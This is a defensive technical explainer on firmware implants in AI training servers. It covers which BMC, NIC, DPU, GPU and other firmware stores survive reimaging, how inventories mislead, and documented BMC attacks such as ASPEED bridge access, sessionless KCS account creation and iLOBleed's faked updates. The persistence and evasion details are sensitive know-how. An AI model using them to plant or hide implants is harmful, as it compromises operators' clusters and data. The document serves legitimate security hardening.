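# BMCs, Network Cards, DPUs and GPUs as Hosts for Firmware Implants in AI Servers

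## The processors inside an AI training server

An AI training server is a computer that holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic of training, and the ordinary processors, memory, drives and network cards that supply them with data. Companies join hundreds or thousands of these servers into a cluster to train a single large model. Each server also contains dozens of smaller processors that don't run its operating system. One monitors temperatures and fan speeds, while others move packets, manage drives or regulate power. Almost all of them run firmware, which is software that a device runs from its own storage, separate from the operating system.

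An implant is unauthorised code or hardware placed in a device to stay there and act for an attacker. Firmware is an attractive place for one because administrators and security software mostly look at the operating system and its disk. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of security in robots and other physical AI systems, describes how an attacker can install malicious firmware that persists across reboots on a small controller that lacks secure boot and authenticated updates (both explained below). The attacker needs access to the controller's firmware storage or its update interface. AI servers contain many small controllers and several much more powerful ones.

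### One eight-GPU server, part by part

For the DGX B300, for example, NVIDIA lists eight B300 GPUs, two NVLink switch chips, two Intel Xeon processors, eight ConnectX-8 network cards, two BlueField-3 data processing units, ten drives and, in the version that runs on ordinary data-centre mains power, twelve power supplies. Other manufacturers build similar servers around the same GPU board. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) describes an eight-GPU server with the same network cards and data processing units but only four power supplies, which are larger.

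The two Xeons and the Linux system they run are the host. Before Linux starts, the Xeons run boot firmware, which NVIDIA calls the SBIOS. It is stored in SPI flash, a small memory chip usually soldered to the board. The firmware prepares the memory, finds the attached devices and loads the operating system from one of two boot drives.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, always-on computer for managing the server remotely. It has its own processor, firmware and network port, and in the DGX B300 it is on a replaceable module. The BMC starts before the host does. In standby, the front power button flashes slowly to show that the BMC is already up, and if fewer than three power supplies work, only the BMC is available. An administrator can use it to see the server's screen, type on its keyboard, attach a remote disk and change boot settings. *nvidia-pcm* (Singh, 2026) describes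 NVIDIA's BMC firmware distribution as derived from OpenBMC, an open-source Linux system for these controllers, so a BMC can be a full Linux machine running many services.

An attacker can use a BMC to tamper with the host. NVIDIA's offensive security team examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends, which supplies much of the industry, and found 18 vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the team also found an interface through which the BMC could read and write the host's SPI flash, and used it to switch off the host's secure boot on a real system. A clean host is therefore weak evidence that the BMC is clean, and an attacker who controls the BMC can compromise the host even after it has been checked.

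The GPUs sit on their own board, the GPU baseboard. Each GPU has start-up firmware (the VBIOS) and several small control processors on the same chip as its arithmetic units. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that these processors probably handle chip management, security and data processing, and that their designs are generally proprietary. Outsiders know less about them than about BMCs. The threat model in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing features, nonetheless includes adversaries who reflash the VBIOS or reach the GPU's configuration through the BMC. The NVLink switches, which carry data between the GPUs, also have firmware.

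This board has a second management controller, which NVIDIA calls the HMC. It collects information about the GPUs and nearby components and passes it to the server's BMC. On one of Lenovo's trays for a newer rack-scale system, the administrator sends the HMC update through the BMC, and the package includes firmware for the processor and the GPUs, according to Lenovo's *compute tray firmware*. That system differs from an eight-GPU server, but it shows how several components can receive their firmware through one controller.

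Network interface cards (NICs) connect the server to the cluster. The eight ConnectX-8 cards attach directly to the GPUs and carry training traffic between servers. Like most devices on the server's internal bus, a NIC can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write host memory without the host's processor copying the data. The *Technical Options* report proposes using NICs to enforce rules on AI computation because they can monitor everything the server sends through them. An implant in a NIC would have access to the same traffic.

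*TurboRetry* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a data processing unit (DPU) as a network card with a built-in multi-core processor and hardware accelerators. The BlueField-3 used in the paper has 16 Arm cores, plus a separate 16-core processor in the path of every packet in and out. The card comes with Ubuntu Linux installed, and NVIDIA calls it a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer". It has 32 megabytes of SPI flash for its firmware, 40 gigabytes of soldered flash for boot software, and a 128-gigabyte solid-state drive for the Linux system. Some models also have a BMC with its own flash chips. The DPU may be the most powerful computer in the server apart from the host and the GPUs.

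The remaining parts have narrower jobs. Every drive has a controller whose firmware determines where data is physically stored. The power supplies run firmware to regulate voltage. Boards commonly use programmable logic chips to sequence power and route control signals. These include small chips called CPLDs and a larger one, called an FPGA, on the GPU baseboard. Each holds a configuration that defines its circuits. PCIe switches direct traffic between the host and its devices. A trusted platform module (TPM) stores keys and records of what the host booted.

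NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists separate firmware versions for 21 kinds of component, which account for more than fifty parts in the machine. The list is incomplete because it gives one version number for the BlueField-3 and none for the Linux system on the card. Components also differ between server models. NVIDIA's parts list for the older DGX H100 includes ten ConnectX-7 cards and no DPU, while the matching firmware guide, *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, includes signal-repeating chips called retimers that the B300 guide does not mention. Anyone checking a server therefore needs the list for that exact model and configuration.

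### How a device decides what to run

Firmware has to be replaceable so that manufacturers can fix bugs in it. On NVIDIA's older DGX servers, an administrator can write new firmware either through the BMC or from the host's operating system, as NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* explains. An attacker who briefly controls the host may therefore be able to reach the update mechanism of components that stay in the server after its operating system is replaced.

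Signed updates are the usual defence. The manufacturer signs each firmware file with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before accepting the file. This protects only the update route. An attacker who clips a programmer onto the SPI flash chip, or finds a bug that allows direct writes to it, bypasses the check.

Secure boot covers that case by checking again at every start. It is a device's refusal to run firmware that lacks a valid signature. The BlueField-3's family of cards, as NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes them, starts up like this:

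1. Power arrives, and the chip runs a short program from read-only memory inside the silicon. Nobody can change this program after manufacture.
2. The program loads the first piece of firmware, and a public key, from storage outside the chip.
3. It computes a hash of the key (a short fingerprint that changes if the key changes) and compares it with a hash held in fuses on the chip. A substituted key fails here.
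4. It uses the key to check the signature on the first piece of firmware.
5. That firmware checks the next piece before handing over to it, and so on up to the operating system. If any check fails, the card halts or enters a special state.

The whole chain depends on the read-only program and the fuses. Engineers call such components a root of trust, meaning that all the other checks assume they behave correctly. If either is wrong, everything above it can be wrong without any check failing.

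Secure boot has similar limits on almost every device. It accepts genuine, signed firmware even if that version has a known vulnerability, so an attacker may be able to reinstall an old version unless the device refuses downgrades. It does not check code that gets in through a bug after start-up, and settings stored beside the firmware may be unsigned. Secure boot also has to be enabled, and NVIDIA's page gives a command to check whether it is on for a particular card.

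Many AI servers also have a root of trust outside the chip it protects. NVIDIA's firmware guide for the B300 lists an external root of trust (ERoT) for each of the BMC, the SBIOS and the GPU tray. On recent GPUs, the external chip and the GPU's own read-only code both authenticate the firmware of the GPU's security processor, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. A forum reply is weak evidence for a design, but this one agrees with the rest of the documentation. ERoTs have version numbers and receive updates, so they are also programmable parts that someone needs a reason to trust.

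In measurement, a device computes a hash of its firmware or configuration before using it and records the result, but does not block bad firmware. In attestation, the device signs its measurements with a key that never leaves it, and another machine checks the signature and compares the measurements with expected values. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* shows that in one of the company's rack-scale switch trays, external roots of trust report on the firmware of the BMC, the FPGA, the boot firmware and the NVLink switch chips. Each root of trust also measures its own firmware. The BMC collects and forwards the signed reports, and the signatures are meant to prevent a compromised BMC from altering them unnoticed. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* provides a set of expected values for each root of trust and the component it protects. The tray's list of attesting parts does not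 include power supplies.

These mechanisms tend to support each other and to fail together. *BARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for detecting tampering with the weights held in AI hardware, acknowledges that if an attacker compromises the trusted firmware layer, its protection is reduced to whatever the underlying platform offers. Most defences that sit above the firmware have the same limitation.

### What reimaging does, and what an isolated cluster is

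Reimaging means wiping the host's system disk and installing a fresh operating system. On the DGX B300, that disk is a pair of boot drives that ship with NVIDIA's version of Ubuntu, the GPU driver and the management tools. An administrator boots the server from the network, a USB stick or a remote disk attached through the BMC. An installer then erases the boot drives, copies a known image onto them and restarts the host.

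People rely on replacing the contents of a server's system disk because most malicious software is stored there, and replacing them removes it without anyone having to find it first. The procedure takes minutes and very little work compared with a forensic examination. It works the same way on a thousand servers and leaves each of them in a state that an administrator can describe exactly.

The operating system installer runs on the host and writes to what the host treats as disks. It does not touch the SPI flash of the BMC or the NICs, the DPU's own solid-state drive or the logic on the boards unless the operator adds those steps. NVIDIA supplies firmware in separate packages, with a separate tool, and estimates that updating a DGX B300's motherboard tray by one release takes nearly two hours when the updates run one after another. Even the boot drives keep their controller firmware when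 the installer overwrites their contents. Restarting the host does not necessarily restart anything else. On the DGX H100, new firmware for the external roots of trust and the CPLDs takes effect only after a cold power cycle, in which someone removes mains power completely, because those chips otherwise keep running. If the administrator installs the new system through the BMC's remote disk, the image also passes through the BMC, which may itself be compromised.

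An isolated cluster is a group of servers with no network connection to the outside. Operators build one to stop valuable data, such as the weights of a trained model, from leaving and to keep intruders out. New data and software arrive on inspected physical media. NVIDIA applied the same idea on a smaller scale after its BMC research, when it advised putting management interfaces on isolated networks and never exposing them to the internet. Isolation works against attackers who do not already have access.

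An implant that is already in a server when the operator seals the cluster does not have to pass the filters at the cluster's edge. It may date from the factory, a distributor's warehouse, an earlier customer who rented the machine, or a few weeks of testing on an ordinary network. The survey of physical AI systems likewise notes that weaknesses in hardware supply chains arise long before the equipment is deployed. Once the cluster is sealed, the implant may be unable to send data out or receive orders, which makes it much less useful for spying, but it could still corrupt results or activate on a set date. Sealing also slows repair, because every firmware update and every list of expected measurements must be brought in by hand.

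Whoever approves such a server, before or after it is installed, has to determine which of its parts could keep an implant through reimaging and how to detect one. Detection is usually harder because the convenient evidence comes from the parts themselves. For example, firmware reports the version numbers shown on the BMC's dashboard, often through another controller. This inventory can be wrong even without an attack. NVIDIA's notes on the B300 describe a bug in which the HMC sometimes missed a network card after a power cycle, and the card's firmware version then disappeared from the management interface.

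## Listing the firmware stores and deciding which survive reimaging

The inventory has one line for each place that holds firmware or settings, so it is longer than the server's parts list. One network card can hold three separately versioned programs. One flash chip can hold both the BMC's program and its saved settings, which administrators erase by different procedures. For each line, the person checking the server needs to know the type of memory, who can write to it, and which of the usual cleaning procedures overwrite it.

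### Making the list

No single tool lists everything, so the work consists of querying several components and reconciling the results.

1. Collect the manufacturer's firmware guide for the exact model and the list of parts ordered with it. Older editions of the guide are worth reading too. The tables that NVIDIA published for two early DGX H100 releases include the ConnectX-7 network cards, while NVIDIA's table of July 2026 omits them, although the cards are still in the machine.
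2. Start the server and let it finish booting. According to Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article, Dell's management controller by design leaves the GPU baseboard off its inventory screen while the server is off. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* describes rare cases in which the DGX H100's BMC gives wrong versions for the GPU baseboard during boot.
3. Read the inventory held by the server's BMC. On NVIDIA's machines a tool called nvfwupd does this over the network through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers.
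4. From the host, list the network cards, drives and TPM with their makers' tools, because the BMC's list may leave them out.
5. Log in to each DPU's own operating system, and to its own BMC if it has one.
6. Open the chassis and count the boards, cards, drives and power supplies against the list.
7. Beside each version number, write down which component supplied it.

### Counting one DGX H100

NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* shows the complete nvfwupd output for one DGX H100. The output has 66 entries, 50 of them for the GPU baseboard. Each of the six power supplies has a version number in three parts, which NVIDIA's release tables label primary, secondary and community, so the 66 entries contain 78 versions.

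The main network cards need a different tool. The sample output in NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* lists three versions for each of eight ConnectX-7 adapters. One is for the adapter's main firmware, and the other two are for small programs (PXE and UEFI) that the host's processors run at start-up so that the server can boot from the network. These bring the count to 102.

| Component | Parts | Separate versions |
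|---|---|---|
| GPU start-up firmware (VBIOS) | 8 | 8 |
| NVLink switch chips | 4 | 4 |
| InfoROMs (identity and configuration data) on the GPUs and NVLink switches | 12 | 12 |
| External roots of trust, GPU baseboard | 15 | 15 |
| PCIe retimers, GPU baseboard | 8 | 8 |
| HMC, FPGA and PCIe switch, GPU baseboard | 3 | 3 |
| BMC and host boot firmware | 2 | 2 |
| External roots of trust, motherboard side | 2 | 2 |
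| CPLDs | 2 | 2 |
| PCIe switches and retimers, motherboard side | 4 | 4 |
| Power supplies | 6 | 18 |
| ConnectX-7 cluster adapters | 8 | 24 |
| **Total** | **74** | **102** |

The total is still too low. The early guide gives update commands for two more ConnectX-7 cards, which carry storage traffic and need a different firmware file from the cluster adapters. NVIDIA's July 2026 table also lists versions for two kinds of Intel network controller, several drive models, the TPM and the FRU data, which identifies each replaceable part. None of these appear in the nvfwupd output.

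The "Up-To-Date" column in that output marks an entry "Yes" even when the installed version is newer than the one in the update package, as it is for 30 of the 66 entries. It marks another 18 "No", but 12 of those are InfoROMs, which the package cannot update. The installed and packaged versions match for only the remaining 18. An operator who wants to compare this server's firmware with reference images (trusted copies of the same versions) would therefore need a different package for most of the GPU baseboard.

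### The survival test

A firmware store keeps its contents through any procedure that does not write to that memory. The table applies this rule to five procedures on a healthy server, using the DGX H100 as the model for vendor updates. NVIDIA's public guides do not describe the storage of every part, so some entries for medium and write access follow common server design, and the operator should confirm them with the manufacturer.

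| Store | Medium | Who can write it | Operating system reinstall | System disk replaced | Vendor firmware update | BMC factory reset | Cold power cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host system disk, including GPU driver files | Flash in the drive | Host administrator; BMC through a remote disk | Replaced | Removed | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| BMC program | SPI flash | BMC's update service, reached from the network or the host | Survives | Survives | Replaced; second copy needs its own step | Survives | Survives |
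| BMC settings | Writable partition of the BMC's flash | BMC administrators; host, if allowed | Survives | Survives | Usually survives | Erased, apart from settings the operator keeps | Survives |
| Host boot firmware | SPI flash | BMC; host update tools | Survives | Survives | Replaced; second copy needs its own step | Survives | Survives |
| Host boot variables | SPI flash, usually the same chip | Host operating system; boot firmware; BMC | Mostly survive | Survive | Usually survive | Usually survive | Survive |
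| GPU board firmware (VBIOS) | Flash beside each GPU | BMC, through the HMC; host update tools | Survives | Survives | Replaced | Survives | Survives |
| GPU and NVLink switch InfoROMs | Small memory on each module | GPU driver; vendor tools | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| GPU baseboard controller (HMC) | Flash on the baseboard | BMC | Survives | Survives | Replaced | Survives | Survives |
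| NIC firmware and its boot programs | SPI flash on the card | Host administrator | Survive | Survive | Main firmware replaced in a separate step | Survive | Survive |
| DPU's own operating system | Soldered flash and a solid-state drive on the card | DPU administrator; host or the card's BMC, if allowed | Survives | Survives | Survives unless the operator reinstalls it | Survives | Survives |
| Drive controller firmware | Flash in the drive | Host administrator; BMC for some models | Survives | Leaves with the system disk; survives in other drives | Replaced for listed models, some of them in a separate step | Survives | Survives |
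| Programmable logic (CPLD, FPGA) | Flash in or beside the chip | BMC, directly or through the HMC | Survives | Survives | Replaced | Survives | Survives |
| External roots of trust | Flash in or beside the chip | BMC, directly or through the HMC | Survive | Survive | Replaced | Survive | Survive |
| Power supplies | Flash in their controllers | BMC | Survive | Survive | Replaced for listed models | Survive | Survive |
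| Memory-module data chips | Small rewritable chip on each module | Host or BMC, unless write-protected | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The memory-module chips hold the size and timing data that the boot firmware reads before it can use the memory. They are tiny and contain no program, so they are poor hosts for an implant. The table still includes them because no vendor package rewrites them and NVIDIA's lists do not mention them.

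The write-access column shows roughly what an intruder who once controlled the host could have reached, including the network cards, the drives and the BMC. NVIDIA's published list of firmware changes for the DGX H100 and H200 includes an option to limit or hide the host's access through IPMI (an older management protocol) and another that closes the operating system's direct path to Redfish. Turning these on restricts later access but doesn't reveal earlier writes, so a server with a previous user needs checking whatever its settings are today.

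### What the common procedures write

An operating system installer overwrites the boot drives and usually adds or reorders an entry in the host's boot variables, which tell the boot firmware which disk to start from. It leaves the other variables alone. On the DGX H100, an administrator can clear them with a separate Redfish command, and a setup option prevents the running operating system from changing them. Replacing the system disk goes slightly further than reinstalling because it also removes the old drive's controller, but the new drive has its own firmware, which has not been checked.

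#### Vendor firmware updates

A full vendor update of the DGX H100 takes several separate jobs. The operator first updates the BMC and restarts it, then uses one package to update the rest of the motherboard side (boot firmware, roots of trust, PCIe parts, power supplies and CPLDs). This package rewrites the BMC again only if the operator forces it. A second package updates the whole GPU baseboard, and NVIDIA does not allow updating a single GPU on its own. The operator then updates the ConnectX-7 cards with a different tool, the Intel cards with Intel's tool, and finally the TPM and certain drives with a third package. From BMC release 26.11.10 on, the motherboard package can also include firmware for three drive models, one each from Samsung, Kioxia and Micron. An operator who stops after the two main packages has updated none of the network cards and at most some of the drives.

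Even the parts that an update covers can keep old firmware, because many of them store two copies so that a failed update leaves a working one. On the GPU baseboard, NVIDIA tells the operator to check that a "background copy" has finished before restarting. For the BMC and the host's boot firmware, the operator has to start the copy with a separate command. Without this step, the second copy presumably stays unchanged, and a device that falls back to it would run the old firmware and anything an attacker had added there.

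A success message does not prove that the tool wrote anything. NVIDIA's early DGX H100 guide shows sample output in which a motherboard update succeeds after eight seconds. In the July 2026 table, the fastest motherboard part with a listed time takes 34 seconds, and the BMC takes nearly 25 minutes. The sample may be only an illustration, or the tool may have found nothing to change. An operator who wants to overwrite a component rather than just update it should check how long the update took and may need the force option, which NVIDIA also uses for downgrades.

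Some parts cannot be rolled back to older firmware packages. Once an operator has installed the July 2026 bundle, rolling back to an earlier one fails for the retimers, even when both bundles contain the same retimer version. NVIDIA calls this a design limitation. An operator who tries to clean a retimer by installing an earlier bundle therefore has to assume that its firmware was not rewritten.

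#### BMC factory resets

A factory reset of the BMC erases its settings and leaves its program in place, so it would remove a script hidden among the settings but not a modified program. The early DGX H100 guide describes the factory-reset command as resetting the system firmware to factory defaults, but the command's log shows a Redfish operation called ResetToDefaults. The Redfish definition, which appears in OpenBMC's *Manager v1*, covers only the manager's settings. Mills, in *Redfish*, a code change that connected this operation to OpenBMC's own reset function, explains that the reset wipes the whole read-write filesystem, including the network settings. The reset takes effect at the next restart because the BMC cannot erase the filesystem it is running on.

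Some manufacturers also let the administrator keep some settings during a reset. Lenovo's *POST*, which documents its version of the reset command, lists variants that preserve users, network settings or both. Another Lenovo manual describes a related command that clears the Redfish database and then refills part of it from the IPMI settings. If the server uses unified accounts, the user accounts do not return to their defaults, so an account that an intruder created could remain. Anyone who relies on a reset should therefore record which variant they ran and recheck the account list.

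A vendor update usually keeps the BMC's settings. When administrators move from either of the two oldest DGX H100 releases straight to version 24.09.1, NVIDIA requires a factory reset to restore the defaults, which would be unnecessary if the update had already erased the settings. Cleaning a BMC through its own functions takes both an update and a factory reset, and both depend on the BMC actually carrying them out.

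#### Power cycles

According to the last column of the table, the contents of every store survive, because flash keeps its data without power. A cold power cycle is still useful because it clears any code that exists only in working memory and makes chips load firmware staged by an update. For the DGX H100, NVIDIA says to unplug all the power supplies for five to six minutes so that the remaining charge drains.

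Several weaker operations have similar names. The command `ipmitool mc reset cold` restarts only the BMC. NVIDIA also uses "cold reset" for `ipmitool chassis power cycle`, which restarts the host and the GPU baseboard while standby power stays on. According to NVIDIA, this activates new boot firmware and GPU baseboard firmware, but not new CPLD or root-of-trust firmware. The update tool for ConnectX-7 cards displays an instruction to reboot, but for firmware 28.36.1010 and later, a reboot does not load the new version properly. The card keeps running its old firmware, with the new version stored in flash, until mains power is removed.

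### Two cases people get wrong

Reimaging does replace the firmware for the GPU system processor (GSP), which on some GPUs takes over start-up and management tasks from the driver on the host. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of its driver manual, states that the firmware files come with the driver and are installed under `/lib/firmware/nvidia/`, in a folder named after the driver version. Because these files are on the host's system disk, installing a clean image removes a tampered copy. If the image itself contains a tampered copy, reimaging spreads it to every server in the cluster, so the image is the place to look for it.

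Unlike the GSP firmware, the VBIOS is stored in flash on the GPU's own board, so installing a new operating system doesn't change it. NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` utility can display a version number for both, which makes it easy to assume that they are stored in the same place. Comparing the files on disk with those in a trusted driver package checks the GSP firmware but not the VBIOS.

For reimaging, a DPU is a separate server, though people tend to treat it as part of the host. The host's installer can finish without error while the card keeps running its old Linux system, with the old accounts and software. Updating the card's network firmware does not reinstall that system either. If the operator installs the host over the network, the image may pass through the DPU. The BlueField also has its own BMC, with a separate Redfish interface and administrator password, according to NVIDIA's BMC manual.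 Resetting the server's BMC does not reset this one. A DPU therefore needs at least three lines in the inventory (network firmware, operating system with its boot software, and BMC), and the operator has to clean each separately.

### How an inventory goes wrong

The simplest inventory failure is omitting a device. On the DGX H100, NVIDIA's tool for the ConnectX-7 cards finds nine devices and fails to read the first, an error NVIDIA tells administrators to expect. That device is an internal bridge that uses the same chip as the network cards but has a separate update process. Because it runs firmware, the inventory should list it with its version marked unknown. In rack-scale systems, an inventory can omit an entire tray. NVIDIA's manual for its GB200 rack systems describes separate firmware and software updates for the NVLink switch trays, which run their own operating system and do not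 belong to any one server.

An inventory can also list parts that are not there. If someone removes a fan module from a DGX H100, the BMC still shows it spinning at 1,848 revolutions per minute, because the firmware converts the voltage of the empty slot into a speed. NVIDIA advises looking inside the chassis. Counting the hardware by hand catches both kinds of error and is the only inventory step that does not depend on firmware.

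Other inventory errors are intermittent. NVIDIA's release notes for the BlueField BMC describe cases in which the version shown for a component, such as the boot firmware, does not change after a successful update. On the DGX B300, NVIDIA has fixed faults that left devices out of the firmware inventory after a power cycle, and one that showed a ConnectX-8 card as healthy when it was in recovery mode. These faults usually show up as a difference between two readings, so it helps to take one after the server has fully booted and another after a cold power cycle, then compare them with each other and with the manufacturer's list of known faults. A difference that persists deserves investigation even if it resembles a known fault, because an altered component could be dismissed as having that fault.

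Comparing the firmware on identical parts within one server is another good way to find an anomaly, but it gives false alarms when those parts are meant to run different versions. On one eight-GPU server, the retimers need a separate update and take different firmware versions depending on their position on the board, according to Supermicro's support answer *Is there a way to update the GPU FW on multiple SYS-821GE-TNHR*. The operator therefore needs the expected version for each position to interpret a mismatch.

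The most serious weakness of the inventory is that most version numbers come from the firmware being checked. An attacker who modifies a genuine release can leave its version number unchanged, and the inventory will look normal. Reading the number by a second route does not help much. A GPU's VBIOS version can reach the operator through the HMC and the BMC, or through the driver on the host, but the GPU supplies it in both cases. Careless tampering may still cause visible problems, such as an update that fails repeatedly on one card or a version that does not change after a cold power cycle. Careful tampering may leave no sign in the inventory, and detecting it requires a hash or copy of the contents obtained by something other than that firmware, such as a separate root of trust or a reader attached to the flash chip.

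## Checking the baseboard management controller

The BMC is the first component to check, because whoever controls it can alter many of the others and because investigators have found a working implant in a BMC. With a single BMC login, an administrator can control the host's screen, keyboard and boot media. *Lights Out*, security researcher HD Moore's slides for the August 2026 Black Hat conference, adds the serial console, power switch and firmware updates to that list. None of this requires the host's cooperation.

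On some Dell servers, the host's boot firmware looks for virtual disks that the BMC provides and runs programs from them before any operating system loads. Dell designed this for its own setup tools, but a compromised BMC could supply other programs in the same way.

In some designs the BMC can also read the host's memory. The fourth generation of HPE's BMC, iLO 4 (Integrated Lights-Out 4), has a 16-megabyte window onto host memory. In 2019, researchers used an iLO 4 to recover the keys of NotPetya, malware that encrypts disks, from a locked host. Others showed the same kind of access from Dell's controller that year.

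Many other servers use a BMC chip made by ASPEED, and the evidence for these is weaker. *Lights Out*, a second deck by Moore for DEF CON the same month, describes host memory access on ASPEED boards as possible but difficult. The older chips reach only the lowest four gigabytes of memory, and the newer AST2600 can write but not read through one of its links. The IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can reach, still applies, but Moore also describes ways for a BMC to turn it off through the host's boot settings, so it is a useful barrier only while those settings are intact.

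### The paths between the BMC and the host

| Path | Direction | What it allows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCS, the host's own channel for IPMI commands | Host to BMC | Adding accounts, changing passwords, updating firmware | An optional filter or privilege setting on some BMCs |
| CHIF, HPE's equivalent | Host to BMC | Full administration | Nothing beyond administrator rights on the host |
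| ASPEED's internal bridges | Host to BMC | Reading and writing all of the BMC's memory | BMC firmware can switch them off |
| Virtual USB devices and disks | BMC to host | Typing at the console, booting a chosen image | Host secure boot and boot settings |
| DMA | BMC to host | Reading or writing host memory | IOMMU, on ASPEED boards |
| Platform management bus | Other components to BMC | Sending data that the BMC has to interpret | Access to the bus |

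The host can send commands to the BMC over KCS (Keyboard Controller Style) without a password. OpenBMC treats these commands as sessionless and gives them administrator rights, so someone with root access to the host can create a BMC account that survives an operating system reinstall. OpenBMC has a filter for this channel, but the operator has to turn it on. Lenovo lets the operator set the channel's privilege level.

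CVE-2019-6260, published in January 2019, is a flaw in ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips. Several bridges inside the chips let a root process on the host read and write any address in the BMC's memory, including the registers that control its flash chip. The process needs no BMC account and sends nothing over the management network. Moore says that manufacturers shipped affected parts for years after the flaw was published. The bridges are part of the silicon, so the BMC's firmware has to disable them. In his DEF CON deck, Moore adds the AST2600 to the chips that ship with bridges enabled and warns that an attacker can later clear the BMC's protective settings. Checking a server that someone else has used therefore includes finding out whether the firmware it ran at the time had disabled the bridges.

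The platform management bus connects the BMC to network cards, power supplies and the GPU baseboard. The BMC requests a description from each part, and the part sets the lengths and counts in its reply. Moore found that the BMC code that reads these replies could overrun its memory, and that nothing on the path authenticates the sender. A counterfeit part or a network card with altered firmware could therefore attack the BMC over this bus. This is a laboratory result, and no real-world use is known. Still, cleaning the BMC may not be enough if a suspect card stays in the server.

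Some servers have a separate management port, while others let the BMC share a port with the host, and an IPMI command can switch between the two. On a shared port, the BMC sits behind the access rules written for the server. Sean Michael Kerner, reporting Moore's talk for Network World, explains that a BMC whose configuration resets can pick up an address on whatever network the shared port is plugged into. A factory reset meant to clean a BMC may therefore expose it, so the port setting needs checking again afterwards.

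### iLOBleed, an implant found in use

The strongest evidence of a BMC implant comes from the Iranian security company Amnpardaz, which announced in December 2021 that it had found a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's control, in iLO 4 firmware. According to The Record, Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which an unknown attacker hid in the controller to survive operating system reinstalls. The attacker also used it to wipe the servers' disks. Hulshof, in *DIVD-2021-00039*, the case file of a Dutch institute that handles vulnerability disclosures, calls this the first known discovery of an iLO rootkit.

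iLOBleed protected itself by pretending to accept updates. When an administrator uploaded new firmware, the implant blocked the installation and displayed a false update screen. It then produced the expected success messages and log entries, and it extracted the new version number and showed it in the right places, as SecurityWeek reports. Someone who updated the firmware and checked the version afterwards would have seen exactly what a clean controller shows.

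HP redesigned the iLO login page in version 2.55, but the implant still showed the old blue picture beside the new version number. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* recommended checking for this mismatch as the easiest test, and warned that the attackers would probably correct the mistake. The test works only for that version of that implant.

When The Hacker News (2021) covered the case, it was still unknown how the attackers first got into the victims' networks. An intruder could install the implant over the network or, with administrator rights, from the host's operating system, which works even with the iLO network cable unplugged. An isolated management network therefore doesn't protect a BMC from someone who controls the host.

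According to HPE's advisory (2022), only iLO 4 was affected, the vulnerability had been public since 2017, and HPE supplied a fix that year. The Dutch case file lists "iLO4 and earlier", but HPE explicitly clears iLO 2 and iLO 3 and is the better authority on its own products. These controllers belong to servers older than today's GPU machines. The case proves that attackers have kept an implant in a BMC and hidden it from the normal checks, but it provides no evidence that anyone has done so in an AI server.

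### CVE-2024-54085 and the government list

MegaRAC is the BMC firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) sells to many server manufacturers. CVE-2024-54085 lets an attacker who can reach MegaRAC's Redfish web interface bypass the login by forging one field of a web request. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes it as building on a similar bypass from 2023, so AMI's customers had to patch two flaws of the same type in about two years.

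On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, though attackers had used BMCs before. Moore's timeline includes iLO break-ins and a ransomware campaign in 2017 and 2018.

In an account relayed by Eclypsium, Todd Beardsley, who used to work on the list, said that CISA adds a flaw after it receives and verifies reports of exploitation. The listing is therefore good evidence that someone used this flaw against a real target. It doesn't identify the attackers or victims, or show how many servers were attacked or what the attackers did once they had administrator access. No public evidence connects the flaw to an implant.

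The listing still matters for an incoming server because a patch closes the login bypass but does not remove an account that an attacker has already added, and it may not overwrite changes elsewhere in the BMC's flash. The operator should find out when the server received the fixed firmware and which networks could reach its BMC before then. A server that ran the old version for months on a reachable network needs the same treatment as one with a known intruder.

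### What NVIDIA found in AMI's firmware

NVIDIA's study, mentioned above for its route from the BMC to the host's boot flash, found 18 vulnerabilities in a firmware image without access to the source code. The team turned them into nine working exploits. One flaw let the team run its own code on the BMC during a login attempt, before the password was checked. The firmware lacked five standard protections against such bugs, including randomised memory addresses and a ban on running code from the stack.

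Other flaws required a login. The BMC encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys beside them. Another function exposed the database, and the researchers retrieved every username and password. They then used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the host's start-up options, which gave them a command line on the host without a host account. Secure boot was off on that machine, but NVIDIA notes that an attacker could have turned it off through the BMC unless the host's boot settings had a password. That password would not have stopped the direct writes to boot flash that the team also tested.

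NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which patched them. The result is more relevant to AI servers than iLOBleed because NVIDIA's own systems use this firmware, but it only shows what an attacker could do.

### Moore's 2026 findings

Moore's survey is much broader and more recent. He collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, unpacked and decompiled what he could, and had several language models look for flaws in the same files. Results varied a great deal between models. Of twelve tracked issues in one part of the iLO 4 firmware, all eight models found the same six, while two others were each found by only one model. Moore then tried to refute each suspected flaw, ran some of the firmware in emulators and tested nine physical servers from two vendors. His files contain 396 write-ups of failed experiments.

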